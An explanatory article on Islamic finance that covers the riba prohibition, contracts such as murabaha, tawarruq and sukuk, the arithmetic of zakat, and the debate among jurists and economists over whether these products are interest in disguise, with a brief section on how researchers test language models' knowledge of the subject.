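# How language models explain interest-free Islamic finance and zakat, and whether they report the form-versus-substance critique

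## Riba, the contracts that avoid it, and zakat

Islamic finance is banking, investment and insurance that follow Islamic law, the sharia. Its central rule is the ban on riba, a gain on loans and certain exchanges that most jurists today take to include bank interest. An Islamic bank sells goods on credit, leases out property or takes a share in a business instead of lending money at interest. The industry's first commercial bank, Dubai Islamic Bank, opened in 1975, according to *Islamic Finance* (Hayat and Malik, 2014), a literature survey for investment professionals. By the third quarter of 2025 the industry had total assets of 4.40 trillion US dollars, 13.4% more than a year earlier, according to the *Islamic Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) of the Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB), the body in Kuala Lumpur that sets prudential standards for the industry. Banks hold about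 69% of these assets, and three quarters of the total is in the Gulf states and in East Asia and the Pacific.

Zakat, the yearly payment that Muslims owe on certain kinds of wealth, belongs to the same body of law. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about both subjects. A model can misstate a rule, or explain the rules correctly but omit that many Islamic economists think Islamic finance products reproduce interest under another legal name.

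### The prohibition

The main text on riba is in the second chapter of the Qur'an, *Surat Al-Baqarah (The Cow)*. Verse 275 contains the objection that trade is just like riba and the flat reply that God has permitted trade and forbidden riba. Verse 276 contrasts riba with charity, which God increases. Verses 278 and 279 require believers to give up any riba still owed to them, on pain of war from God and his Messenger. Those who repent may keep their principal: "you do no wrong, nor are you wronged."

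The passage does not define riba. IRTI's *Islamic Banking* explains that the Arabic word literally means "increase". The Sahih International translation of the Qur'an renders it as "interest", although some jurists dispute that the two are equivalent. Older English translations often used "usury". *"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance* (El-Gamal, 2003) connects the change of word with the rise of Islamic economics in the twentieth century. Hayat and Malik leave riba untranslated because they think any English word causes more confusion than clarity.

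Classical jurists distinguished two kinds of riba. Riba al-nasi'a, the riba of deferral, is an increase in return for time. For example, a lender hands over 100 and takes back 110 a year later, or a creditor extends a debt that has fallen due by a year in return for a larger sum. Riba al-fadl, the riba of excess, arises when two people swap unequal amounts of the same commodity on the spot, such as two measures of poor dates for one measure of good ones. The ban on such swaps rests on reports about the Prophet, not on the Qur'an. The best-known report lists gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt.

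So riba and interest are not quite the same. The swap of dates involves no interest, yet jurists may count it as riba. Conversely, most jurists allow a shopkeeper to charge 100 for a carpet today or 110 for payment in a year, because the shopkeeper is selling a carpet and not money, though an economist would call the extra 10 interest. Nearly all of Islamic banking depends on that permission.

The majority view is that any interest on a loan of money is riba, whatever the rate, the purpose of the loan or the wealth of the borrower. According to a document translated by El-Gamal, 85 scholars and the representatives of 35 countries declared at a 1965 conference in Cairo that interest on any type of loan is riba. In 1985 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists in Jeddah under what was then the Organization of the Islamic Conference, held that interest fixed at the start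 of a loan is riba, and so is a charge for extending a debt that has fallen due. Hayat and Malik list this ruling, *Rulings on Usury-based Bank Transactions and Dealing with Islamic Banks*, among the most frequently cited.

IRTI describes the equation of riba with interest as a consensus of jurists, which slightly overstates their agreement. In the sixteenth century Ebusuud Efendi, the mufti of Istanbul, defended interest-taking by pious foundations as a practical necessity. El-Gamal also records three narrower readings from modern scholars. Rashid Rida confined the Qur'an's strict prohibition to increases that a creditor imposes after the debt is contracted, Ma'ruf al-Dawalibi to interest on loans for consumption, and Abdul-Razzaq al-Sanhuri to compound interest. Hayat and Malik find the dissenters generally unconvincing and say that many of them never answer the arguments for the majority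 view.

The most famous modern dissent covers only bank deposits. In October 2002 the chairman of a bank in Egypt asked al-Azhar, a major centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, about accounts that promise a fixed return. The bank's sample letter showed 100,000 Egyptian pounds earning 10% over the year. Al-Azhar's Islamic Research Institute, under Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, approved such accounts in a fatwa, a jurist's non-binding opinion on a question of Islamic law. Its members reasoned that the depositor is an investor and the bank an investment agent, and that no verse or prophetic report stops the two from agreeing on the profit beforehand. Semi-official newspapers in Egypt hailed the fatwa as a declaration that bank interest was lawful. But El-Gamal stresses that Tantawi and the other supporters still regarded interest-bearing loans as forbidden.

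The Fiqh Academy rejected the fatwa within weeks. Its members objected that a depositor is legally a lender, and that a genuine investment partner takes a share of any profit, never a fixed percentage of the capital. They added that conventional banks use deposits to make interest-bearing loans, a point El-Gamal accepts as plainly valid. The statement "Most jurists hold that bank interest is riba" is therefore accurate, but "All Muslims agree" and "al-Azhar has permitted interest" are not.

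### The contracts, step by step

If a lender may not profit from a loan, a financier who wants a return must either own something first or share in a venture. Each contract below does this differently, and the order of the steps matters. Jurists also forbid excessive gharar (uncertainty about essentials such as the price or the existence of the goods). A well-known prophetic report bars people from selling what they do not possess.

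Murabaha is a sale at cost plus a disclosed mark-up. The Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), a standard-setter in Bahrain, distinguishes ordinary murabaha from the banking kind, in which the customer promises in advance to buy. A customer who wants a car chooses one and asks the bank to buy it. The bank buys the car from the dealer, becomes its owner, and resells it to the customer at the higher price. The customer then owns the car and pays later, in instalments or in one sum. Clement Henry's introduction to *Islamic Finance*, Ali's collection of papers from a 2004 forum at Harvard, gives the example of a car that costs 20,000 dollars, for which the customer pays 22,000 a year later. A one-year loan of 20,000 dollars at 10% would cost the same.

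The legal difference lies in the interval between the two sales. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Keeping a Promise and Murābaḥah to the Purchase Orderer* (1988) allows the contract only if the seller already possesses the goods, bears the risk of loss before delivery, and bears the consequences if the buyer returns them for a hidden defect. The academy ruled that a one-sided promise binds the person who made it once the other party has spent money in reliance on it. It did not allow a promise that binds both sides with no way out, because the bank would in effect be selling goods it does not yet have. In practice the interval can be very short. Henry speaks of a second or two, and banks sometimes appoint the customer as their agent, so that the customer buys the car for the bank and then from it. After the resale the debt is fixed. The bank may not increase it in return for more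 time, and it can usually decide whether to give a discount for early payment.

In an ijara, or lease, the bank buys an asset such as a house or a machine and rents it to the customer. The bank owns the asset and bears the risks of ownership for the whole term. The asset's use must be lawful and the asset must be durable, so a bank can lease out a lorry but not a sack of flour. In many of these leases, the customer owns the asset at the end. For homes, banks often combine the lease with a shrinking partnership. Suppose the bank pays 80% of the price and the buyer 20%. The buyer pays rent on the bank's share and gradually buys it, paying less rent as the share shrinks, until the buyer owns the whole house. The parties may base the rent on the local property market or, as is common, on a benchmark interest rate.

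Sukuk do for investors roughly what bonds do in conventional finance. AAOIFI defines them as certificates of equal value that represent undivided shares in the ownership of assets, of the use of assets, or of a particular project. A common form rests on a lease:

1. A government or company sells a building to a special-purpose company, a legal shell that exists for this one transaction.
2. Investors buy certificates from the shell, and their money pays for the building.
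3. The shell leases the building back to the seller, and the rent goes to the investors.
4. At the end of the term the seller buys the building back at a price that it promised at the start, and the investors get their capital.

The investors own the building in the meantime only if the first step is a true sale. In that case the sukuk are "asset-backed", which means the investors' return comes from the asset and they have no claim on the original seller if it falls short. Otherwise the sukuk are "asset-based", and the investors depend on the seller's credit. Hayat and Malik cite a 2010 study by Dusuki and Mokhtar that found only 11 asset-backed issues among 560. The market has since grown much larger, with 1.10 trillion dollars of sukuk outstanding in 2025 by the IFSB's figures.

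The founders of Islamic banking had profit-and-loss sharing in mind, which has two main forms. In a mudaraba, one party supplies the money and the other does the work. They agree on a ratio for dividing profit, but if the venture loses money, the financier bears the loss and the manager goes unpaid. With 100,000 dollars of capital and a 60:40 split, a profit of 20,000 gives the financier 12,000 and the manager 8,000, but the financier bears all of a 20,000 loss. In a musharaka, all the partners put in capital and own the venture jointly. They may divide profit as they agree, but they bear losses in proportion to their capital. Neither form lets a partner demand a fixed return on capital, such as 8%, regardless of how the venture does. Al-Azhar's institute set aside this rule against fixed returns.

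Under the original plan, a bank would have used mudaraba twice, with savers investing in the bank and the bank investing in businesses. Henry writes that banks found this too risky because they had to compete with conventional banks that offered steady returns. The Fiqh Academy observed as early as 1988 that most Islamic banks did most of their business through murabaha. Banks still share profits mainly with depositors, through investment accounts. But they smooth the payouts, and Hayat and Malik note that cases of account holders bearing a loss are conspicuously rare.

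Tawarruq, which banks and regulators also call commodity murabaha, is for customers who want cash. Suppose a customer needs 10,000 dollars. The bank buys metal for 10,000 and sells it to the customer for 11,000, payable in a year. The customer immediately sells the metal to a third party for 10,000, and so has the cash now and owes the bank 11,000. The IFSB, which considers only financial risk and not the religious question, notes that the parties usually hold the commodity only briefly and that it is not central to the purpose of the deal.

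El-Gamal writes that only a minority opinion within the Hanbali school, one of the four Sunni schools, permits tawarruq. Bay al-ina is a similar contract without the third party, in which the customer sells the good back to the bank for less than the credit price. Hayat and Malik reported in a 2014 survey that banks in Malaysia used bay al-ina widely, while scholars in the Gulf states generally rejected it.

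### Who decides what complies

No single authority can settle such a disagreement. In most cases the bank's own sharia board, a panel of jurists who issue fatwas on its products and review its conduct, decides first. Under AAOIFI's governance standard, the shareholders appoint the board, which has at least three members. The bank pays the members, which is an obvious conflict of interest, and a few scholars hold many of the positions. A 2011 study cited by Hayat and Malik found that the twenty busiest scholars each held between 14 and 85. Scholars who defend the arrangement point to a shortage of people who know both Islamic law and finance.

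AAOIFI, which dates from 1991, publishes sharia standards that many of these boards follow, but the standards have legal force only where a state grants it. Some regulators adopt them with changes. The State Bank of Pakistan's *Adoption of AAOIFI Shariah Standards*, for instance, covers seven of them and adds the central bank's own clarifications and amendments. Malaysia's central bank and securities commission each have a central sharia board, and under a 2013 law, scholars who disregard the central bank's rules risk up to eight years in prison. Britain supervises Islamic banks under the same regime as all other banks. In 2004 the English Court of Appeal refused to apply "the principles of Glorious Sharia'a" to a financing contract because it found the phrase too vague to mean anything in law.

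Banks and scholars widely cite the opinions of fatwa bodies, such as the Fiqh Academy in Jeddah and the institute at al-Azhar, but these opinions do not bind anyone who prefers another authority. The correct answer to whether a product is permitted can therefore differ between Kuala Lumpur and Riyadh.

### The rules of zakat

The Qur'an's passage on riba includes zakat, alongside prayer, among the marks of a believer. Zakat is one of the five pillars of Islam and, unlike voluntary charity, it is obligatory. Its rules are mostly arithmetic, but whether it reduces inequality is an empirical question.

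A person owes zakat only on a holding that reaches a minimum, the nisab. For gold this is 20 dinars of the Prophet's time, or about 85 grams. For silver it is 200 dirhams, or about 595 grams. For cash and trade goods, the owner compares their market value with the value of the gold or silver minimum. Authorities differ on which metal to use. The silver minimum is now worth much less, so far more people owe zakat under it. The owner must also have held the wealth for a full lunar year of about 354 days. People who reckon by the solar calendar often pay about 2.58% instead of 2.5% to make up for the eleven extra days.

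The zakat rate on gold, silver, money and trade goods is 2.5%. The owner's home, a family car and the tools of a trade are exempt. Farmers pay zakat on crops at harvest, without waiting a year. They owe 10% of a crop watered by rain or rivers and 5% of one they pay to irrigate. Livestock has its own scale, which sets the amount due in animals.

Take someone who has owned 100 grams of gold bars for a lunar year and has no debts. The holding exceeds 85 grams, so zakat is due, and by the rule that most jurists follow it is due on all 100 grams:

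100 g × 0.025 = 2.5 g

The nisab is a threshold, not a tax-free allowance like the one in an income tax, so a person who reaches it pays from the first gram. Someone with 84 grams of gold owes nothing, and someone with 85 grams owes 2.125 grams. Charging only the 15 grams above the nisab in the example would give 0.375 grams, which is wrong. The schools of law disagree about some of what goes into the calculation. Hanafi jurists, for example, count gold jewellery that a woman wears, while most jurists of the other three Sunni schools exempt it. Jurists have also long disagreed about the part of a holding above the nisab. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, exempted that part until it reached a fifth of the nisab, which for gold is 17 grams. On this view the extra 15 grams in the example are exempt, and the owner pays 2.125 grams. Abu Hanifa's two chief companions and the other schools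 charge the excess in proportion, which gives the 2.5 grams above.

The Qur'an (9:60) limits the recipients of zakat to eight categories: the poor, the needy, those who collect and administer it, people the community hopes to win over, slaves and captives seeking freedom, debtors, those who strive in the cause of God, and stranded travellers. Jurists disagree about how broadly to interpret some of these categories, especially "the cause of God", but a mosque or a government cannot spend the money as it likes.

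### How researchers test a model's knowledge

The simplest way to test a language model on these rules is multiple choice. The model picks one of several options, and a program checks its pick against the answer that the test's makers count as correct. Scoring is quick and exact, but guessing among four options earns 25% on average, and a model may recognise a right answer that it could not have produced. Other tests require a written answer, which shows whether the model can explain a contract or work out the zakat due. Human graders, ideally trained in Islamic law or finance, score each answer for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. They are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree, so careful researchers have several people grade the same answers and report how often their scores match. A second language model can grade the answers more cheaply. It is given the question,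 the answer, scoring instructions and usually a reference answer, and it returns a mark. It can grade thousands of answers in an hour, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is marking, or give higher marks to long, confident prose, so researchers check a sample of its marks against those of human experts.

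## The dispute within Islamic economics over form and substance

Islamic banks do most of their business through sales and leases that commit the customer to fixed payments, much as a loan does. The form-versus-substance critique is that such a product can satisfy the rules of Islamic law while having the same economic effect as the interest-bearing loan it replaces. Both devout jurists and secular economists make this argument, but the two groups draw very different conclusions from it.

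### Equal payments under different contracts

A business that needs a 100,000-dollar machine and can pay for it in a year could borrow 100,000 from a conventional bank at 5% and repay 105,000. Under a murabaha, a bank instead buys the machine for 100,000 and resells it to the business for 105,000, payable in a year. Either way, the business gets the machine now and pays 105,000 in a year, and the bank gains 5,000. The bank can also set its mark-up to match the current interest rate.

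If the business needs cash for wages, a murabaha does not help because there is no machine to buy, but the business can use a tawarruq instead. It buys metal worth 100,000 from the bank for 105,000 on credit and sells it to a dealer for 100,000 in cash, which leaves it with a debt of 105,000. If the dealer takes a commission of 0.2%, the business keeps only 99,800, and the cost of the money rises from 5% to about 5.2%, slightly more than a borrower would pay for the same result.

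Sukuk can match a bond just as closely. Suppose a government raises 100 million dollars for five years with lease-based sukuk on a building, and promises to repurchase the building for 100 million at the end. The parties set the yearly rent at a benchmark interest rate plus one percentage point. Investors then receive exactly what a floating-rate bond would pay them. They get 5 million in a year when the benchmark is 4%, 7 million when it is 6%, and their 100 million back at the end, even if the building is by then worth 80 million or 130 million.

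Real sukuk have worked this way. Motani and Coats's *Purchase Undertakings in Recent Sukuk Issuances*, which cites prospectuses from 2006 and 2007, describes partnership sukuk that pay investors a pre-set amount, determined for example by an interest rate. The company raising the money usually promises to buy back the investors' units at their original book value, which equals the principal. Investors also price sukuk like bonds. When Sharjah Islamic Bank sold $500 million of five-year sukuk in September 2026, the yield was 5.85%, or 1.05 percentage points above five-year US Treasury bonds, according to Khaleej Times' *Sharjah Islamic Bank raises $500m through 5-year sukuk* (2026).

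### Where the contracts differ

The payments match only if everyone pays on time and nothing happens to the goods. The table shows what the business in the example would owe in other cases. It assumes simple interest and a lender who charges the same 5% a year on overdue sums.

| | Loan at 5% | Murabaha | Tawarruq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives now | 100,000 in cash | A machine worth 100,000 | 100,000 in cash |
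| Customer owes after one year | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Customer settles after six months | 102,500 | 105,000, less any rebate | 105,000, less any rebate |
| Customer pays six months late | 107,625 | 105,000, plus any gift to charity | 105,000, plus any gift to charity |

The Islamic customer gains most when a payment is late. A lender's claim grows with every month of delay, but a murabaha debt stays at 105,000. To discourage delay, many banks have the customer promise at the start to give a set sum to charity if a payment is late, so that the bank does not profit from the delay. The bank still bears the cost of waiting for its money, and it presumably recovers some of that cost from all its customers through a higher mark-up.

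A borrower who repays a conventional loan early usually avoids the remaining interest, while a murabaha customer who settles early usually depends on the bank's goodwill for a rebate. Malaysia's central bank requires banks to give the rebate, which protects customers and also makes the contract work more like a loan.

The bank owns the machine until the resale. If a fire destroys it before then, the bank loses 100,000 dollars and the customer owes nothing, whereas a borrower would still owe a conventional lender the full amount. The size of the bank's risk depends on how long it owns the machine. If the machine has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, a bank that owns it for one day bears an expected loss of about 2.74 dollars, against a mark-up of 5,000 dollars. In an ijara that lasts a year, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars. The lessor can insure against it, but the premium is then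 a real cost of ownership. An ijara therefore differs economically from a loan much more than a quick murabaha does.

The two kinds of bank also have different rights over the debt. A conventional bank can sell its claim on 105,000 to an investor today for, say, 102,000. Most jurists forbid an Islamic bank to do this, because the investor would be paying money now for more money later. El-Gamal reports that Malaysia's Islamic banking laws allowed such trading, which gave the country a relatively sophisticated money market, and that jurists from the Arab world and Pakistan mostly rejected the practice. Malaysia later became more conservative to attract foreign investors.

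### Critics who want stricter practice

Many of the critics accept that bank interest is riba. Their complaint is that Islamic banks have let it back in.

M. Nejatullah Siddiqi, an Indian economist who won the King Faisal International Prize for Islamic Studies in 1982, made this case against tawarruq in *Drowning in debt* (2007). In his view, the ban on interest turns lending into charity, so people who want a profit must trade or invest. He allows one exception, for ordinary trade credit. He argues that tawarruq restores lending as a business. It also makes borrowing easy, which he thinks is dangerous for households and governments.

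His economic argument starts from the fact that every tawarruq creates a debt larger than the cash it delivers. Suppose a borrower invests the 100,000 and ends up with 102,000. The project has created wealth, yet the borrower owes 105,000 and is 3,000 poorer, while the financier is 5,000 richer. Siddiqi adds that lenders choose the customers most likely to repay, who may not have the best projects. *Economics of Tawarruq* (2007), a longer version of the argument, describes how investors trade the resulting debts, whose prices move on news and even rumours, until an "inverted pyramid" of financial claims rests on a small base of real assets. He also rejects the usual defence that tawarruq ties finance to real goods, because a single car can be used in dozens of deals without moving.

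Siddiqi concludes from this that an instrument whose harms far outweigh its benefits cannot comply with the sharia, even if its contracts are correct. Jurists have long weighed the benefits of a practice against its harms, and he complains that AAOIFI's standards ignore this test. He also thinks that the bans on selling debt have failed in practice. Scholars in the Gulf who forbade the sale of debts still let banks sell them as a minority of a larger package of assets, so in the end, he writes, every debt can be sold.

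The argument has two difficulties. First, most of the harms come from debt finance in general, and a bank's murabaha also leaves the customer owing more than the cash price, so Siddiqi relies heavily on the exception for trade credit. Second, the harms are predictions, which *Drowning in debt* supports with reasoning but no measurements. Siddiqi concedes that some people need cash and that society would have to help them in another way. Later in life he went further and criticised the legal foundations of the whole field. According to Auda (2025), in *Professor Najatullah Siddiqi's Vision for the Future of Islamic Economics*, he wanted economists to start from the family instead of the market, and to give cooperation a larger role and debt a subsidiary one.

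The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took a narrower position in *Essence and Types of Tawaruq* (2009). It permitted classical tawarruq, in which a person buys a commodity on credit and independently sells it to someone else for a lower cash price. It prohibited organised tawarruq, in which the financier arranges the second sale, directly or through an agent. It also prohibited the inverse form, in which the bank gets the cash and the depositor is the financier. The academy reasoned that the two sides collude to use the commodity as a trick for exchanging cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba.

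The payments in the permitted and prohibited forms can be identical, such as 100,000 in cash against a debt of 105,000. The academy therefore judged a contract by whether the customer really trades or merely signs papers in a scheme that the bank has prepared, not by whether its cash flows match those of a loan. Much of the banks' practice fails the academy's test. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law* (2007) quotes a product description in which Saudi Arabia's National Commercial Bank promised to help with the whole process "so you can get the proceeds in your account quickly".

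The resolution is not binding, and banks have continued to offer the product. A council of the Muslim World League had already made the same distinction between classical and organised tawarruq. A sharia scholar who took part in the debate cited those earlier rulings in Islamic Finance News' *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it* and favoured improving how banks carry out tawarruq over banning it. On this view, the commodity and its delivery must be real, and the customer must be free to keep the metal. These reforms would answer the academy's objection but not Siddiqi's, because the debt would be just as large.

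On sukuk, the most awkward critic for the industry was Muhammad Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist who then chaired AAOIFI's own sharia council. In *Sukuk and their Contemporary Applications* (2007) he accepted that most sukuk represent ownership of something, which bonds do not. But he identified three mechanisms that make them pay like bonds:

1. The investors receive a percentage based on an interest rate, and the manager keeps any profit above it as an "incentive".
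2. If profits fall short of that percentage, the manager lends the investors the difference and recovers it later.
3. The manager promises to buy back the assets at their original price, whatever they are worth by then.

Usmani illustrated the incentive with a venture that should earn 15% when the interest rate is 5%. Poor management cuts the return to 10%, but the investors still receive 5% and the manager keeps the other 5% as a reward for good management. Usmani considered this repugnant but did not call it forbidden. He did consider the loan unlawful, because the Prophet prohibited combining a sale with a loan. He also held that a manager, partner or investment agent may not promise to buy at face value, because that promise guarantees the investors' capital. He warned that if jurists allowed it, Islamic banks could guarantee deposits in the same way, removing the only difference between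 their deposits and conventional ones.

Defenders of these structures argued that Sharia boards had approved imperfect products so that a young industry could survive, and would tighten the rules later. Usmani agreed that the boards had been right to make allowances when Islamic banks were few, but he objected that the banks were moving the wrong way, competing to offer every feature of the interest-based market. Issuers also told him that rating agencies would not give sukuk an investment grade unless the principal was guaranteed. He answered that agencies that do not distinguish lawful from unlawful profit should not decide how Islamic products work.

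In February 2008, AAOIFI accepted much of his argument and barred managers of partnership and agency sukuk from promising to buy the assets at face value. But it still allowed the tenant in a lease-based sukuk to promise to buy the building at its original price, so the example above of the 100 million dollar building remained acceptable.

Mehmet Asutay, a political economist at Durham University, is concerned less with particular contracts than with whether the industry meets the aims of the people who first proposed it. They wanted finance to serve social justice and development. In *Conceptualising and Locating the Social Failure of Islamic Finance* (2012), he argues that an industry that grows by financing consumption and property through debt-like contracts has failed socially, even if its contracts comply with Islamic law. He wants other institutions, such as social banks and microfinance,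 to take up the original aims.

The reply to Asutay is that banks cannot do this with other people's savings. Henry, introducing Ali's 2005 collection, notes that even the Islamic Development Bank, which is government-owned and less driven by profit, had to reduce its mudaraba and musharaka business to stay financially viable. That is a good reason for a commercial bank to prefer murabaha, but a weaker defence of the industry's claim to offer a different kind of economy.

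### Critics who doubt that all interest is riba

Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist at Rice University, agrees with much of this criticism but not with its starting point. He believes that a large part of conventional finance does not conflict with Islamic law, though some of it does. He finds it paradoxical that jurists condemn interest and then approve products that any business student would classify as interest-based debt.

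El-Gamal calls the practice "Shari'a arbitrage". In ordinary regulatory arbitrage, lawyers take a product that one country forbids and rebuild it from parts that another allows. In *Limits and Dangers of Shari'a Arbitrage* (El-Gamal, 2005), the forbidden product is a conventional loan. Bankers, lawyers and jurists re-engineer it for pious Muslims who refuse to use conventional loans, and these customers pay the extra fees.

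Islamic finance often requires two descriptions of the same deal. In 1999 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, allowed a bank to offer murabaha finance because it was "functionally equivalent" to secured lending or a logical outgrowth of it. The sharia boards of American home financiers assured customers that their documents used words such as "loan" and "interest" only because regulators required them. Customers also received the tax form for mortgage interest and could use it to deduct the mark-up or rent.

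El-Gamal predicts that competition will push banks from murabaha towards tawarruq. A murabaha on a car involves two sales of the car, with taxes and registration fees. Tawarruq in metal is cheaper, even for a customer who wants a car. Each cut in costs removes part of the trade that separated the product from a loan, so the profit motive pushes the industry away from the principles it advertises. He also warns that criminals could exploit the chains of companies and commodity sales that separate a loan from its source, because they resemble the "layering" that money launderers use.

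El-Gamal would judge finance by the purposes of the law. If a household took on excessive debt through an approved contract, he would count that as a failure. He concludes that good Islamic finance would attract people who do not care whether it is called Islamic. One can object that he undervalues what customers are paying for. They benefit from a fixed debt that cannot grow, and those who believe that God requires a sale get something of value from a sale, even when the payments are the same.

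Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, criticizes Islamic economics itself from outside the field. In *Islam and Mammon* (2004) he argues that the field began in late colonial India and owed more to the wish for a distinct Muslim identity than to economic problems. He thinks the Qur'an's ban on riba was aimed at an Arabian practice of doubling a borrower's debt on default, and he regards Islamic banking as largely interest under other names. He doesn't argue for making the banks stricter, because he sees no economic case for abolishing interest.

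Believers can accept Kuran's history and still reject his conclusion. A movement for Muslim identity may have read the law correctly, and a religious duty still binds even if it has no economic advantage. His argument mainly challenges Islamic economists' economic claims, such as that abolishing interest brings justice and stability.

Both camps can therefore say that "Islamic finance is interest in disguise" and recommend opposite things. Usmani and Siddiqi want Islamic banks to give up the disguised products, while El-Gamal wants Muslims to reconsider which conventional products they need to avoid.

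### The defence of legal form

Defenders answer the cash-flow comparison with verse 275, which permits trade and forbids riba in reply to the objection that the two are alike. On their reading, the people who made that objection had noticed that a seller's gain and a lender's gain can be equal, and the Qur'an rejected the conclusion they drew from it. Defenders therefore think critics repeat the objection when they show that a bank earns 5,000 on a murabaha, as it would on a loan at 5%.

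This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that equal payments settle the matter, but not to Usmani or the Fiqh Academy. They accept the verse and ask whether a given deal is trade at all, and in a typical organised tawarruq none of the parties wants the metal.

Under a well-known principle of Islamic law, whoever bears the risk of an asset is entitled to the gain from it. Usmani uses this principle to defend murabaha even when the bank appoints the customer as its buying agent. As agent, the customer holds the goods in trust, and any loss falls on the bank. The risk passes to the customer and the debt begins only when the bank accepts the customer's offer to buy. El-Gamal considers this distinction obsolete, because a modern lender with a lien on the goods is in nearly the same position. The calculation above supports him on the amount of risk when the bank owns the goods for a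 day. But if the goods were destroyed, a judge would still need to know who owned them to decide who bears the loss.

Defenders also point out that form often matters a great deal in law. El-Gamal reports that many practitioners use the example of marriage, in which a contract separates a lawful relationship from a grave sin. He thinks the analogy fails because sexual relations are forbidden until a contract permits them, whereas commercial dealings are permitted unless they contain something forbidden, such as riba. Structuring a deal as a sale therefore cannot make it lawful if it contains riba. He also cites a classical maxim that contracts are judged by their meaning, not their wording.

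Yet classical jurists did accept some legal devices, or hiyal. The usual precedent is the example of poor and good dates from the previous section. The Prophet told a man to sell the poor dates for money and buy good ones with it instead of making the forbidden swap, so the man got the same dates lawfully. A change of form can therefore matter, and a device is not wrong merely because it reaches a result that another contract could not lawfully reach.

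Jurists disagreed about how far this goes. El-Gamal sets out a series of deals, each of which delivers 100 dollars now for 105 in a year:

- In a plain loan at 5%, the gain is riba, and all jurists forbid it.
- In bay al-ina, the borrower sells the lender a stapler for 100 in cash and buys it back for 105 on credit. Hanbali and Maliki jurists forbade this. Abu Yusuf, a leading Hanafi, and al-Shafi'i, the founder of another school, allowed it if the first sale did not stipulate the second. They judged each sale separately, because a jurist cannot see what the parties intend.
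- In tawarruq, a third party sells the stapler to the lender and buys it back from the borrower. Most jurists disapproved of this too.
- With a fourth party, the deal no longer has a name in the classical books, which did not discuss it.

A jurist who examines each sale in the series separately will find nothing wrong at any stage after the loan, while one who examines the arrangement as a whole will find a loan at every stage. In 2009 the Fiqh Academy looked at the whole arrangement when the bank organises it, and at the separate sales when it does not. The approach of Abu Yusuf and al-Shafi'i is defensible because a law that punishes suspected motives is hard to apply, but it is difficult to extend to a bank that advertises the intended result.

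### Evidence on prices

If Islamic banks really share profits with depositors, the payouts should follow the banks' own results, rather than interest rates as they would if the accounts were conventional deposits under another name. Economists have tested this mostly in Malaysia, where Islamic and conventional banks operate side by side and publish comparable rates.

The best-known test is Chong and Liu (2009), *Islamic banking: Interest-free or interest-based?*, which examined how Malaysian Islamic banks used their money and what they paid depositors. Only a negligible part of the financing was strictly profit-and-loss sharing. For deposits, past changes in conventional rates helped predict changes in Islamic rates, which economists call Granger causality, and the two rates kept a stable relationship over the long run. Chong and Liu concluded that Islamic banking in practice is not very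 different from conventional banking.

Later research on Malaysia has similar findings. *Are deposit and investment accounts in Islamic banks in Malaysia interest free?* uses monthly rates from January 1994 to December 2012 for both banks and finance companies. It finds that changes in conventional interest rates affected Islamic profit rates, but not the reverse. Samad (2022), in *Is there any Causality between the Islamic Banks' Deposit Returns*, reports a significant positive correlation between the two, although a correlation cannot show which rate leads.

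These results are strong evidence against the claim that Islamic deposits pay returns under a separate system of profit-sharing, but weaker evidence that the deposits are legally loans. Banks that compete for the same savers will offer similar returns whatever their contracts, and the smaller sector will tend to follow the larger. Malaysian savers seem to regard Islamic and conventional deposits of the same term as only weak substitutes, which suggests that many see a difference that the rates do not show. A finding from one country with both Islamic and conventional banks need not hold where almost all banks are Islamic.

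Banks have rarely hidden the connection. According to El-Gamal, HSBC told car buyers in the United Arab Emirates in 2003 that its Islamic payments were competitive with conventional car loans. It added that the sharia requires a compliant transaction "regardless of the price of the good or how that price is determined". Most jurists accept this point, since a grocer may lawfully set his profit margin by looking at what a wine merchant earns. The pricing studies therefore mainly undermine the promise of a different economic system, and only slightly weaken the legal case for a particular murabaha.

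### Standard 62 and Pakistan's deadline

A current reform shows how much practice would have to change to meet the critics' demands. In November 2023 AAOIFI published a draft of Standard 62, a new sharia standard for sukuk. According to *United Arab Emirates*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a key change is that lease-based sukuk would require an actual transfer of ownership to the investors. That would move the market from asset-based sukuk, in which investors depend on the issuer's credit, to asset-backed ones.

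Investors objected that they had bought something like a bond and wanted to keep it. The rating agency Fitch warned, in Zawya's *AAOIFI Standard 62's final form, adoption to determine impact on sukuk*, that it could not rate an instrument whose repayment depended on the market price of the assets. Usmani had heard the same objection in 2007. AAOIFI said in a press release on 28 April 2025 that its sharia board was amending the draft in response to comments. Later that year its secretary general, Omar Mustafa Ansari, told Bloomberg that the standard was "on hold" for at least one more round of consultation, according to EnterpriseAM.

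*Sukuk at a turning point* (Naoufal, 2026) reports that the standard was still a draft in June 2026. In Naoufal's interviews, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's says that after a true sale the issuer's other creditors could not compete with the sukuk holders for the assets. Fitch's head of Islamic finance replies that legal ownership does not guarantee better recoveries, since it has been tested in court in hardly any large sukuk defaults. Governments may also be unable or unwilling to transfer an airport or a port to investors. An executive at Standard Chartered calls the bond-like form a "critical bridge" that made sukuk investable worldwide, which is again the argument from gradual reform.

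Some issuers have acted ahead of the rule. *The Future Of Islamic Finance* (Simpson and Ahlesaadat, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia structured a sovereign sukuk in line with the draft in September 2025 and received far more orders than it needed. Issuers in the United Arab Emirates added similar terms on the transfer of assets, then scaled them back. AAOIFI's annual conference in October 2026 had five working sessions, but Standard 62 was not among the topics listed in The Lahore Times' *Pakistan's Riba Deadline Looms As Islamic Finance Scholars Meet* (2026).

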